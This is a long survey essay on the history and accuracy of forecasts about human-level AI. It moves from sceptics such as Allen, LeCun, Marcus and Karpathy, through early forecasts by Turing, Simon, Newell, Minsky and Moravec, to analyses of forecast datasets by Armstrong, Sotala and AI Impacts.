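AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks Allen and Greaves's argument into steps and lists three ways to get the necessary software: understand the brain, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves have to show that none of the three will succeed by 2045, but their "complexity brake", the claim that progress slows as understanding deepens, applies mainly to understanding the brain.

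Allen and Greaves wrote that Kurzweil's "laws" are only generalisations about the past, which work until they don't. Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen did not seem to have read his book. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, reprints long extracts from both sides. Kurzweil compared his laws to those of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas particle, but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable, and he thinks the same is true of individual research projects and technology as a whole. This comparison makes his laws look more reliable than they are, because a gas contains an enormous number of particles that move almost independently, whereas research projects are far fewer, and a recession or a change of fashion can affect most of them at once.

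Kurzweil's reply about the brain is better. He argued that specifying every circuit separately would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. The genome has room for only tens of millions of bytes of design information, so most of the brain's 100 trillion connections must come from repeated patterns and from learning. This suggests that engineers could write a fairly simple learning system and have it learn the rest from experience. Language models work roughly this way. A short program defines the network, and training sets the billions of numbers inside it. Kurzweil's argument doesn't show that scientists will soon understand the brain, though, since a short set of instructions can still be very hard to follow.

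These models already count against Allen and Greaves's argument, because developers built them without a theory of cognition. A defender could answer that no existing system has reached human level and that closing the remaining gap will require such a theory. A human-level machine built without one would prove Allen and Greaves wrong.

Their claim that real breakthroughs don't arrive when people predict them also counts against their own confidence. Armstrong and colleagues similarly say that project managers can schedule "grind" but not "insight". They compare predicting an insight to predicting when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. If AI depends on such insights, nobody can be sure whether it is near or far away.

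In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a different reason for expecting a long wait. He worries less about the limits of machines than about human malice, stupidity and greed bringing down civilisation first, so progress in AI research cannot resolve his doubt.

### LeCun, Marcus and Karpathy

The best-known sceptics of recent years accept that human-level machines are possible. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, says that larger language models will not reach human level. He thinks they lack a model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. In talks in 2025, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly two million bytes a second through the eyes. The total is about 10¹⁴ bytes, as much as the text used to train a large language model. A person would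 need hundreds of thousands of years to read that text. He concludes that machines will have to learn from something like sight as well as text.

LeCun also has a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model cannot recover, the probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is

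P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong and cannot recover from an error, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 percent chance of being correct, and one of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1 percent chance. The assumption that it cannot recover is the weak point of this argument. Developers now train models to reason at length and check their own work, and such models often do better when they write more. GPT-6 Astra's results in research mathematics would be almost impossible if errors built up in this way.

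LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours and that a child can clear a dinner table without special training. If an ordinary language model could control a robot well enough to clear a table in an unfamiliar kitchen, also without special training, that would be strong evidence against his view. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against it, but the test consists of simple computer puzzles.

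Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of neural networks, is mainly concerned with reliability. In a June 2025 essay, he argued that language models do not build stable models of the world that they can consult and update. He gave the example of a model that could recite the rules of chess correctly and then make an illegal move. He wants developers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, so he would keep part of the approach that Dreyfus rejected.

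Marcus's claim is easy to test in a narrow field such as chess. His example would no longer hold if a language model played hundreds of full games without an illegal move and without help from a chess program. General reliability is harder to test, because he could always find some task on which a model still fails. A maximum error rate on a wide range of ordinary work would be a fairer standard. Marcus has proposed some concrete tests himself.

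Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led the development of Tesla's self-driving software, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. By AGI he meant a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, a demanding standard because it includes physical work. He said that AI agents could not yet replace an employee or an intern because they did not keep learning, could not use a computer well enough and had trouble with anything other than text. He thought researchers could solve these problems, but that it would take years.

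Karpathy bases his estimate on his experience with self-driving cars. He recalled a faultless ride in one about ten years earlier, yet the companies still had a long way to go a decade later. He says each additional "nine" of reliability, from 90 percent to 99 and then to 99.9, takes about as much work as the one before. An agent that must get 20 steps right in a row would finish 12 percent of its tasks if each step were 90 percent reliable, 82 percent at 99 and 98 percent at 99.9. An impressive demonstration may therefore come many years before a useful product. The comparison may make him too pessimistic about office work, where most mistakes are less dangerous than a car crash and a person can check the result. His forecast will be wrong if an AI system meets his definition well before 2035, or if none has met it long afterwards.

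### The sceptics' own record

The table holds the sceptics' claims to the same standard as Goertzel's forecasts.

| Sceptic | Claim | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1965 | The optimism of the time would fade | Not soon | Right |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Tasks that need fringe consciousness, such as chess, require a new kind of computer | Not by this method | Wrong by 1997 |
| Lighthill, 1973 | Machine recognition of handwriting is "completely out of reach" | No date | Fair at the time; machines now read it |
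| Lighthill, 1973 | Poor prospects for versatile, commercially useful translation programs | No date | Right for decades, then wrong |
| Lighthill, 1973 | The 1970s are too early for teaching machines that use natural language | Not soon | Right |
| Allen and Greaves, 2011 | No singularity by about 2045 | Not soon | Open |
| LeCun, 2022 | No model trained only on text will learn that an object moves with the table it is on | Not by this method | Wrong within about a year |
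| Marcus, 2024 | No robust solution to AI's false statements by the end of the year | Not soon | Right |
| Karpathy, 2025 | AGI is about ten years away | Not soon | Open |

According to a reference article on the *Lighthill report*, Lighthill also expected researchers to abandon general-purpose robots within 25 years. They had not done so by 1998, and several companies now build humanoid robots.

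LeCun made his claim about the table on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He said that no text explains something so obvious, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. He can still argue that answering correctly in words is different from understanding how objects move, but that is a weaker claim than his original one.

When Marcus made his prediction in March 2024, he also predicted seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, and no massive advance beyond it. Several companies did catch up with GPT-4 that year, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. But in September 2024 it released o1, which reasoned at length before answering and was much better at mathematics. Marcus did not define a massive advance, so it is unclear whether o1 was one. His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* is even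 harder to grade, because its title gives no specific limit that a later model could pass.

Sceptics have often been right that a particular promise would not be met on time, but they have done much worse at naming things that machines could not learn or that a whole method could not do. Those failures count against their explanations more than their dates, since a person can be wrong about what is missing and still be right that human-level AI will take a long time. The sample is also small and probably unfair to sceptics, because people have more reason to remember one who lost to a chess program than the many who correctly said that some announced machine would not work.

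## Forecasts made from 1950 to 2000 and what happened

Many of the promises that Dreyfus and Lighthill doubted came from a few researchers who founded the study of artificial intelligence in the 1950s and predicted when it would achieve specific goals. Some forecast human-level intelligence, while others forecast a single task, such as winning at chess, that they thought would require intelligence. Machines have since done most of those tasks, usually decades later than forecast and often by methods that were of little use for anything else.

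### Turing's five-minute test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the conversation game now called the Turing test. He believed that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. This means the computer would fool people in at least 30 percent of games, compared with 50 percent for a perfect imitation.

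Turing also specified that the machine would need to store about 10⁹ binary digits. The computer at Manchester, where he worked, held about 165,000, so his forecast assumed that storage would grow about 6,000-fold. He thought engineers could manage this and that the main problem would be programming. He wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would take fifty years to fill the store. He therefore suggested writing a much simpler program that could learn, and then teaching it like a child.

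Computers had the forecast storage by 2000, when an ordinary personal computer had roughly 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) of working memory. They did not have the forecast ability to converse. In American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, an article from around that time, a former judge of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, recalls that he always recognised the programs after a couple of questions. He asked one how it felt about declawing cats, and it responded with a question about his childhood pets. When he repeated his question, it replied that guinea pigs were about as smart as cucumbers.

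The first claim to have met Turing's figure of 30 percent came in 2014, when the chatbot Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human. It would have fallen short if it had convinced two fewer. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for poor English and gaps in its knowledge.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, provided much better evidence in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 284 people, some students and the rest paid volunteers from an online platform. In each of about 1,000 games, an interrogator held two text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and after five minutes had to decide which one was human. The researchers told some of the language models to adopt the persona of a shy young person who knew internet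 culture and used slang. Other models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human.

| Program | Interrogator chose it as the human | Interrogator was right | Meets Turing's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 44% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | 62% | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% | Yes |
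| ELIZA | 23% | 77% | No |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% | No |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with its persona to be human more often than they did the real people. Two models without a persona also met Turing's lower threshold. But ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's own words into questions, came within seven percentage points of that threshold. Five minutes of small talk with an untrained interrogator is an easy test, much easier than the two-hour interviews in Kurzweil's bet with Kapor.

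On this evidence, Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late. He was right that programmers would do best to write something that could learn, but he greatly underestimated the hardware this would need. Llama 3.1 405B consists of 405 billion numbers of 16 binary digits each, or about 6.5 × 10¹² digits in total, some 6,500 times Turing's figure. A smaller model might also pass, so this may not be the minimum.

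Turing also forecast that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". The *American Heritage* article contradicted such talk at about that time, and the dispute has continued since. Turing was more cautious about his game on BBC radio in 1952. The mathematician Max Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing agreed that it would take at least 100 years. If a computer wins Kurzweil his bet by 2029, Turing will have been too pessimistic about the hard version of his test by more than twenty years.

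### The Dartmouth summer

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues asked for funding for ten researchers to work together for two months in 1956. They wanted to find out how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in a summer.

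"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. It said that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the greater obstacle was researchers' inability to write programs that made full use of them.

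The participants came and went during the summer and mostly worked on their own projects. The most impressive program they discussed was the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic, but Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw had largely written it beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal "wildly inaccurate", but think it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time, and certainly more reliable than the predictions of an outsider such as Dreyfus.

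"A significant advance" is too vague to grade exactly, but the aims themselves can be compared with what happened. Machines began to write fluent prose on almost any subject around 2020, more than sixty years after the meeting. Software was part of the reason, as the four proposers expected, but hardware mattered far more than they thought. One of them, Nathaniel Rochester, had helped to design the IBM 701, which could do about 16,000 additions a second. Training the language model GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, which would have taken the 701 some 600 billion years.

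### Simon and Newell's ten years

Simon gave the most famous set of AI forecasts in an after-dinner speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He had written it with Newell, and it appeared the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years:

1. A computer would be the world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
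2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints Simon and Newell's grounds for their forecast. They cited a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another that designed small electric motors, a computer at the University of Illinois that composed in the style of Palestrina, and the Logic Theorist. One program played a fair game of checkers, while several others played only rudimentary chess. Simon and Newell warned that successful examples were still very few, but said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that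 "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

The mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to use such words about machines without defining them. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Simon and Newell replied that they used the words exactly as people use them to describe human behaviour. Their 1958 *Letter to the Editor* also addressed Bellman's charges that the predictions were incorrect and sensationalist.

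#### Chess, thirty years late

No computer was close to the world championship by the end of 1967. The strongest program, MacHack, had just entered its first tournaments against club players. The next year David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet John McCarthy and the British AI researcher Donald Michie that no computer would beat him within ten years. Levy won the bet in 1978.

In May 1997, almost forty years after the ten-year forecast was made, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by three and a half games to two and a half.

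Much of the delay came from hardware. In 1957 a program by Alex Bernstein at IBM chose seven plausible moves at each turn and looked four turns ahead, counting both players'. It therefore compared 7⁴, or 2,401, final positions in about eight minutes, or five a second. Forty years later, Deep Blue examined some 200 million a second, 40 million times as many. That is about 25 doublings, or one every 19 months. At that pace, a program in 1967 would have been only about eighty times as fast as Bernstein's.

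Simon and Newell expected a program to win through rules of thumb rather than speed. The rules would lead it to the few moves worth considering, as experience does for a strong player. Programmers could not write good enough rules, so they relied on faster search. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess programmer who had read about the program behind the prediction and laughed, because he "knew too much about chess". No program had good judgement of its own until 2017, when AlphaZero reached superhuman strength while examining about 80,000 positions a second, far fewer than Deep Blue.

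The exact wording of the chess prediction also makes it hard to judge. Simon and Newell were clearly forecasting a machine that could beat the best human player, and on that reading the prediction came true thirty years late. But Sullivan (1997) points out in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* that Kasparov's match with Deep Blue was not for a title recognised by any major chess organisation. Official championships are only open to people, so a strict reader could say that the rules bar computers and the prediction is void.

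Deep Blue won by listing legal moves, following them forward, and scoring the resulting positions by features such as the safety of the king. IBM had built special chips for this, and its engineers had tuned the scoring with help from a grandmaster. Neither the chips nor the scoring would have helped it understand a children's story, so the victory did not mean what the forecasters had expected. In 1957 it was natural to suppose that a machine would need general abilities such as learning, planning and concentration to play chess well, because in people great skill at chess goes with these abilities. American Heritage reports that once the excitement had passed, most people took the match as proof that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculation.

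#### Theorems, music and psychology

In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved that all Robbins algebras are Boolean, a problem in logic that mathematicians had failed to solve for some sixty years. Sullivan considers this the closest match to the second prediction, but notes that the program did not "discover" the theorem, because Herbert Robbins had posed the question in the 1930s. The prediction came true 29 years late if proof alone is enough. If the computer must also come up with the theorem itself, the delay is closer to sixty years, and it is still hard to separate the computer's contribution from that of the people using it.

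Whether the musical prediction came true depends on which critics are asked and how many must agree. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard a piece by Bach, an imitation of Bach by a living composer and another by David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence. Most listeners chose the program's piece as the real Bach. The concert took place thirty years after the deadline, and an imitation that fools an audience is weaker evidence than a new work that critics admire.

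The prediction about psychology failed partly because psychologists had little chance to use computers. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies had a machine, but Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that as late as 1969 the center had run no simulations of thinking on it. In 1965–66 the machine ran for an average of 83 hours a week, including 56 hours of debugging and maintenance. Large numbers of psychologists began to describe the mind as a computer only when personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s. Even then, most of their theories were not programs. The prediction also allowed for "qualitative statements", a term so loose that a generous grader could still count the prediction as met about fifteen years late.

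Simon and Newell's four predictions each specified "within ten years", and none had come true by 1967. In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon still called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again. His assessment is defensible if the aim was only to name things that computers would one day do.

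### Human level within a generation

In *The Shape of Automation* (1965), Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man could do. This was far more ambitious than the chess prediction, since it covered manual work as well as thought. Simon based it partly on the General Problem Solver, a program that he and Newell hoped would handle any problem that could be approached with rules of thumb. According to American Heritage, they abandoned the program as overambitious in 1967.

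No machine came near Simon's standard in 1985, and none meets it in 2026. Software could not cope with unfamiliar problems, and robots still could not work reliably in ordinary surroundings. Simon's economic forecast in the same book was better. He thought that even when machines could do everything, people would keep an advantage in face-to-face services and in work that requires adapting to rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment.

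I. J. Good first guessed that machines capable of designing their own successors would arrive in 1978. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes his estimate of the cost as $10^(8.7 ± 1.0), or about $500 million, with a range of $50 million to $5 billion. In 1965 he allowed more time, calling it "more probable than not" that people would have an ultraintelligent machine by the century's end. He defined this as a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. No such machine existed by the end of 2000, and none does now.

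Good did attach a probability to his forecast. If "more probable than not" meant 51 percent, his squared error is 0.26, while a forecaster who was 90 percent sure would have scored 0.81. He was also partly right about the means. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces passages in which he wrote that computers might switch a million times faster than the brain but would still need to do many things at once. Today's neural networks run on chips that work this way. However, Good thought that designers would first have to understand more about the brain or human thought, and language models have improved greatly with little help from research on either.

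In 1967 Marvin Minsky, the head of the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". If a generation is thirty years, his deadline was 1997. He was extrapolating from rapid early progress, in which programs had solved calculus problems and analogy questions like those in intelligence tests.

The next problems were harder because they needed common sense. By the 1970s, researchers had found that they could not make a computer understand a simple children's story as well as a four-year-old does. If a girl in a story shakes her piggy bank and hears nothing, a child infers that the bank is empty. Programmers had no practical way to give a computer all such knowledge. Cycorp, an American company, tried to enter it by hand. By about 2000 it had compiled millions of descriptions and rules but had not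 produced a machine that could learn as a child does. Minsky himself said in 1982 that AI was one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken.

Funding also fell, as the American defence department became less willing to pay for open-ended AI research in the early 1970s and the Lighthill report had a similar effect in Britain. But the field had already failed to deliver what it had promised, so the cuts better explain why progress stayed slow than why it first slowed.

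#### The quotation in *Life*

Critics often quote a much bolder forecast attributed to Minsky. In November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach on Shakey, a mobile robot in California. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being and be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and soon afterwards have powers beyond calculation.

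Minsky denied having said this, and no known recording settles the matter. The timetable is much shorter than the one he had published three years earlier. Darrach wrote that many of Minsky's colleagues said they would need fifteen years, and few of the researchers whom Michie surveyed in 1972 expected a human-level machine within ten. The forecast was wrong by 1978 at the latest, but it is weak evidence about Minsky's own judgement. His "within a generation" forecast is more reliable evidence because he published it in a book.

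### Moravec's hardware and Vinge's window

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his forecasts on hardware, as Kurzweil later did. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated that a computer would need 10 trillion operations a second to match a human brain. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. He thought robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years.

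Ten years later, in the article *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), Moravec set out his estimate in detail. He began with the retina, the part of the nervous system whose work engineers could most easily compare with a program's. The retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. Matching the retina would therefore take

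10 × 1,000,000 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so multiplying the estimate for the retina by that figure gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. This is ten times Moravec's earlier estimate and a hundredth of Kurzweil's. The calculation assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computation for its size as the retina, and that 100 instructions is a reasonable estimate of what a computer needs to do the work of a retinal cell.

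Moravec attributed the failures of the 1960s to slow hardware. He argued that from 1960 to 1990 a typical AI program had only about a million instructions a second to work with, because as computers got cheaper, researchers gave more people a machine instead of giving each program more power. If matching the brain takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second, those programs ran on hardware 100 million times too slow, and Simon and Minsky could hardly have succeeded with any software.

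Moravec's hardware forecasts came true early. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer from 1,100 Apple desktops for about $5 million, and it passed 10 trillion operations a second. Microsoft's Xbox Series X, a $499 games console from 2020, can do about 12 trillion. This comparison makes Moravec's forecasts look slightly better than they were, because a console reaches that speed only on simple arithmetic done in parallel. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, also judged that computers were still on track with Moravec's hardware forecasts.

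Robots advanced more slowly than Moravec forecast. In his book *Robot* (1998), he expected general-purpose robots with roughly the abilities of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human being by 2040. In 2010 most household robots were single-purpose vacuum cleaners. Moravec had pointed out in 1988 that it was easier to make a computer do well on an intelligence test than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. His dates for robots assumed that software would follow soon after cheap hardware, but software for the physical world has developed slowly. The forecasts for 2038 and 2040 are still open.

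In 1993 Vernor Vinge forecast that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, a window that has not yet closed. He was right that it would not come before 2005, though few people in 1993 would have disagreed. In 2010 he kept the same dates and called the singularity the most likely near-term outcome, barring a catastrophe. He also said that the machines or enhanced people he had in mind would surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". A program that outdoes mathematicians but still makes mistakes a child would avoid does not meet that standard.

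### The forecasts compared

Each delay in the table runs from the last date the forecast allowed until the event, or until 2026 if the event has not happened. The table is based on the assumption that no existing system has reached human level across the full range of mental work, which some people in the industry dispute.

| Forecast | Date named | Result | Delay | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
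| Turing, 1950: a computer fools people in 30% of five-minute games | About 2000 | Met late | About 25 years | Software, and hardware for learning |
| Turing, 1950: nobody contradicts talk of machines thinking | 2000 | Missed | 26 years so far | People still disagree about the word |
| Turing, 1952: no success with all questions allowed for at least 100 years | 2052 | Open | – | – |
| Dartmouth, 1955: a significant advance in one summer | 1956 | Missed, though vague | Over 60 years for fluent language | Software and hardware |
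| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion | 1967 | Met late | 30 years | Hardware; chess proved easier than general intelligence |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: important new theorem | 1967 | Met late | 29 years for a proof; nearly 60 for discovery | Software |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: music of aesthetic value | 1967 | Met late, on a loose reading | About 30 years | Software; imitating a style proved easier than general intelligence |
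| Simon and Newell, 1957: psychology as programs | 1967 | Missed | Never met in the strict sense | Few psychologists had usable computers |
| Good, 1959: machines that design better machines | 1978 | Missed | 48 years so far | Hardware and software |
| Simon, 1965: any work a man can do | 1985 | Missed | 41 years so far | Software and robotics |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Missed | 26 years so far | Hardware and software |
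| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved | About 1997 | Missed | About 29 years so far | Software for common sense; later, funding |
| *Life*, 1970: average human intelligence (disputed quotation) | 1973–78 | Missed | 48 years so far | Hardware and software |
| Moravec, 1988: brain-scale hardware in a $10 million machine | Before 2010 | Met | – | – |
| Moravec, 1988: the same in a $1,000 machine | 2030 | Met | – | – |
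| Moravec, 1988: robots with human intelligence are common | 2038 | Open | – | – |
| Moravec, 1998: general-purpose robots at lizard level | 2010 | Missed | About 16 years so far for use in ordinary homes | Software |
| Moravec, 1998: robots at human level | 2040 | Open | – | – |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open | – | – |

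## What collections of public forecasts show

Famous forecasts are a poor sample of what people have predicted, because a bold claim that failed is easier to remember than a cautious one. To get a better sample, the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature. They found 257 predictions about AI from the 1950s onwards, and 95 of these gave some kind of date for a machine of roughly human ability. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded from these 95 that nobody is good at forecasting such a machine. One of their main findings was wrong, but other researchers have since corrected the collection and learned more from it.

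### Turning 95 statements into dates

The forecasters had expressed themselves in many different ways, so Armstrong reduced each statement to a single year.

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50 percent probability, he took that year.
- If several experts had given a joint forecast, he took the date of the median expert.
- If the forecast concerned a machine somewhat below human level or far above it, and the forecaster gave no other date, he left the date as it was.

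The last rule mixes different events, but Armstrong thought the errors would roughly cancel out, since the collection had about as many forecasts of one kind as of the other. He also had to guess what some phrases meant. "Within thirty years" might mean any time in that period, with a midpoint fifteen years away, or a deadline thirty years away. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis of the same collection, gives the example of two people who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years". Armstrong's rules could place their forecasts fifty years apart, though the two people probably mean much the same thing.

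Armstrong published the collection in *AI timeline prediction data* and encouraged readers to work out their own dates. The collection included his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

The experts' forecasts were often fifty years apart. At least one forecast in any such pair must be wrong by 25 years or more, so many of the forecasters were bound to be badly wrong.

Of the 95 forecasts, 34 (36 percent) put AI between 16 and 25 years after the forecaster was writing, which fits the old complaint that AI is always about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala mention a cynical explanation, that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too distant for anyone to prove the forecaster wrong during his career. The cluster doesn't show that forecasters think this way, because twenty years is also a natural answer for someone who expects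 AI within a working lifetime but not soon.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results because of psychological research on expert judgement. Experts do well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. People who forecast the first human-level machine are predicting a unique event and may wait decades for feedback.

### The mistake about experts

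Armstrong and Sotala claimed that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's. They compared 62 forecasts by "experts" with 33 by "non-experts" and found that 34 percent of the expert forecasts and 39 percent of the non-expert forecasts predicted human-level machine intelligence in 16 to 25 years. The graphs of the two sets had almost the same shape, which suggested that both groups were guessing in the same way. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the claim in their 2014 paper on famous predictions.

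Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts actually sorted forecasters by how they had arrived at a date. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The 62 "experts" were the forecasters whose method was listed as "expert authority". That label seems to have meant either that an expert gave no reason beyond intuition or that a non-expert relied on experts. The other group therefore included experts who had given reasons. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Ben Goertzel counted as a non-expert, and Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the disputed article in *Life*, counted as an expert.

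Grace found only about ten obviously doubtful labels, so the column roughly matched expertise. But it was too imprecise to support any conclusion about experts.

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Sotala accepted the correction but still thought experts were bad at predicting when AI would arrive. He pointed out that they disagree widely, that many of their past forecasts were false, and that psychological research gives little reason to expect them to be good at such predictions. The disagreement does show that many individual experts are wrong, but AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) argues that the forecasts may still be fairly informative when taken together, since the middle of a wide spread can be close to the truth even if most individual dates are not.

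### The 65 forecasts that remained

AI Impacts cleaned the collection and reduced it from 95 entries to 65. It removed summaries of surveys, duplicates, forecasts not about general AI, and some data gathered in a biased way. If a person had made several forecasts within ten years, it kept only one. It also added a few forecasts that the original search had missed. The median date under Armstrong's rules stayed at 2030.

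AI Impacts also replaced Armstrong's single date with two: the latest year in which the forecaster says AI will probably not exist yet, and the earliest year by which they say it probably will. Someone who says "about 2045" supplies 2045 for both, but someone who says only that AI will not be here by 2080 supplies only the first. The medians were 2033 for the first date and 2037 for the second.

With better categories, the groups no longer looked alike. The table combines AI Impacts' figures for forecasts made since 2000 with percentages that Armstrong calculated after Grace found the error. The median is for the second of the two dates, the year by which forecasters thought AI would probably exist.

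| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, since 2000 | Forecasts since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 | 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 | 16 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 | 6 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 | 6 |

The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI to arrive 18 years earlier than the median researcher in the rest of the field did. The groups are so small that a few different answers could change this gap considerably, and AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers had made their forecasts before the other researchers did. The table also can't show which group is right.

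AI Impacts then looked at whether the forecast horizon had changed. If every forecaster had predicted the same calendar year, the horizon would have shrunk by a year each year, and the correlation between forecast date and horizon would be −1. If the date made no difference, the correlation would be zero. The actual correlation was 0.13, so later forecasters looked slightly further ahead, if anything, and date accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in horizons. But most of the forecasters wrote within about twenty years of one another, so the correlation provides little evidence about changes since the 1950s.

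The six forecasts from before 1980 do stand out. All six had horizons shorter than the median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would do so is

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64

or about 1.6 percent. The founders of the field therefore seem to have been unusually optimistic, even compared with later people who made public forecasts.

### Who makes a public forecast

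Even the cleaned collection came mostly from a few circles. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed past AI forecasts in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that three groups accounted for about 70 percent of it:

- the first AI scientists, who made five of the forecasts before 1971
- a close group of futurists who met through email lists in the 1990s, with 18 forecasts
- people whom the transhumanist Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012, with 23 forecasts.

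Kruel published most of his interviews on LessWrong, a website created by the institute that paid for the search. Muehlhauser suspects that researchers with other contacts, for example in machine learning, would have found a different set of forecasts. His first group also weakens the calculation about the six early forecasts, because colleagues who share hopes don't give independent answers.

People who expect AI early are also more likely to publish their forecasts. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* suggests that authors like to say something surprising, and that people worry more about an event they expect in ten years than about one they expect in a hundred. A book's subject can have the same effect. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but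 the other five may have no reason to. A researcher who collects the forecasts in these books will find a median in the 2020s, although the median for all ten authors is 2050.

Researchers can make this worse when they record the forecasts. The original collection counted Kurzweil's side of his bet with Kapor as a forecast but left out Kapor's. It also included several 70-year estimates from people who had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later, or never. The collection recorded only those who chose the first answer, so the 70-year figure came from the wording of the question.

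Surveys reduce the problem because they also reach people who would never write a book about AI. AI Impacts compared the medians of seven surveys with public statements by similar people. Three medians fell within the range of the statements, three were 7, 11 and 23 years later, and one was two years earlier. AI Impacts summarises the difference as roughly a decade on one page and less than a decade on another, but neither figure is precise because there were so few comparisons.

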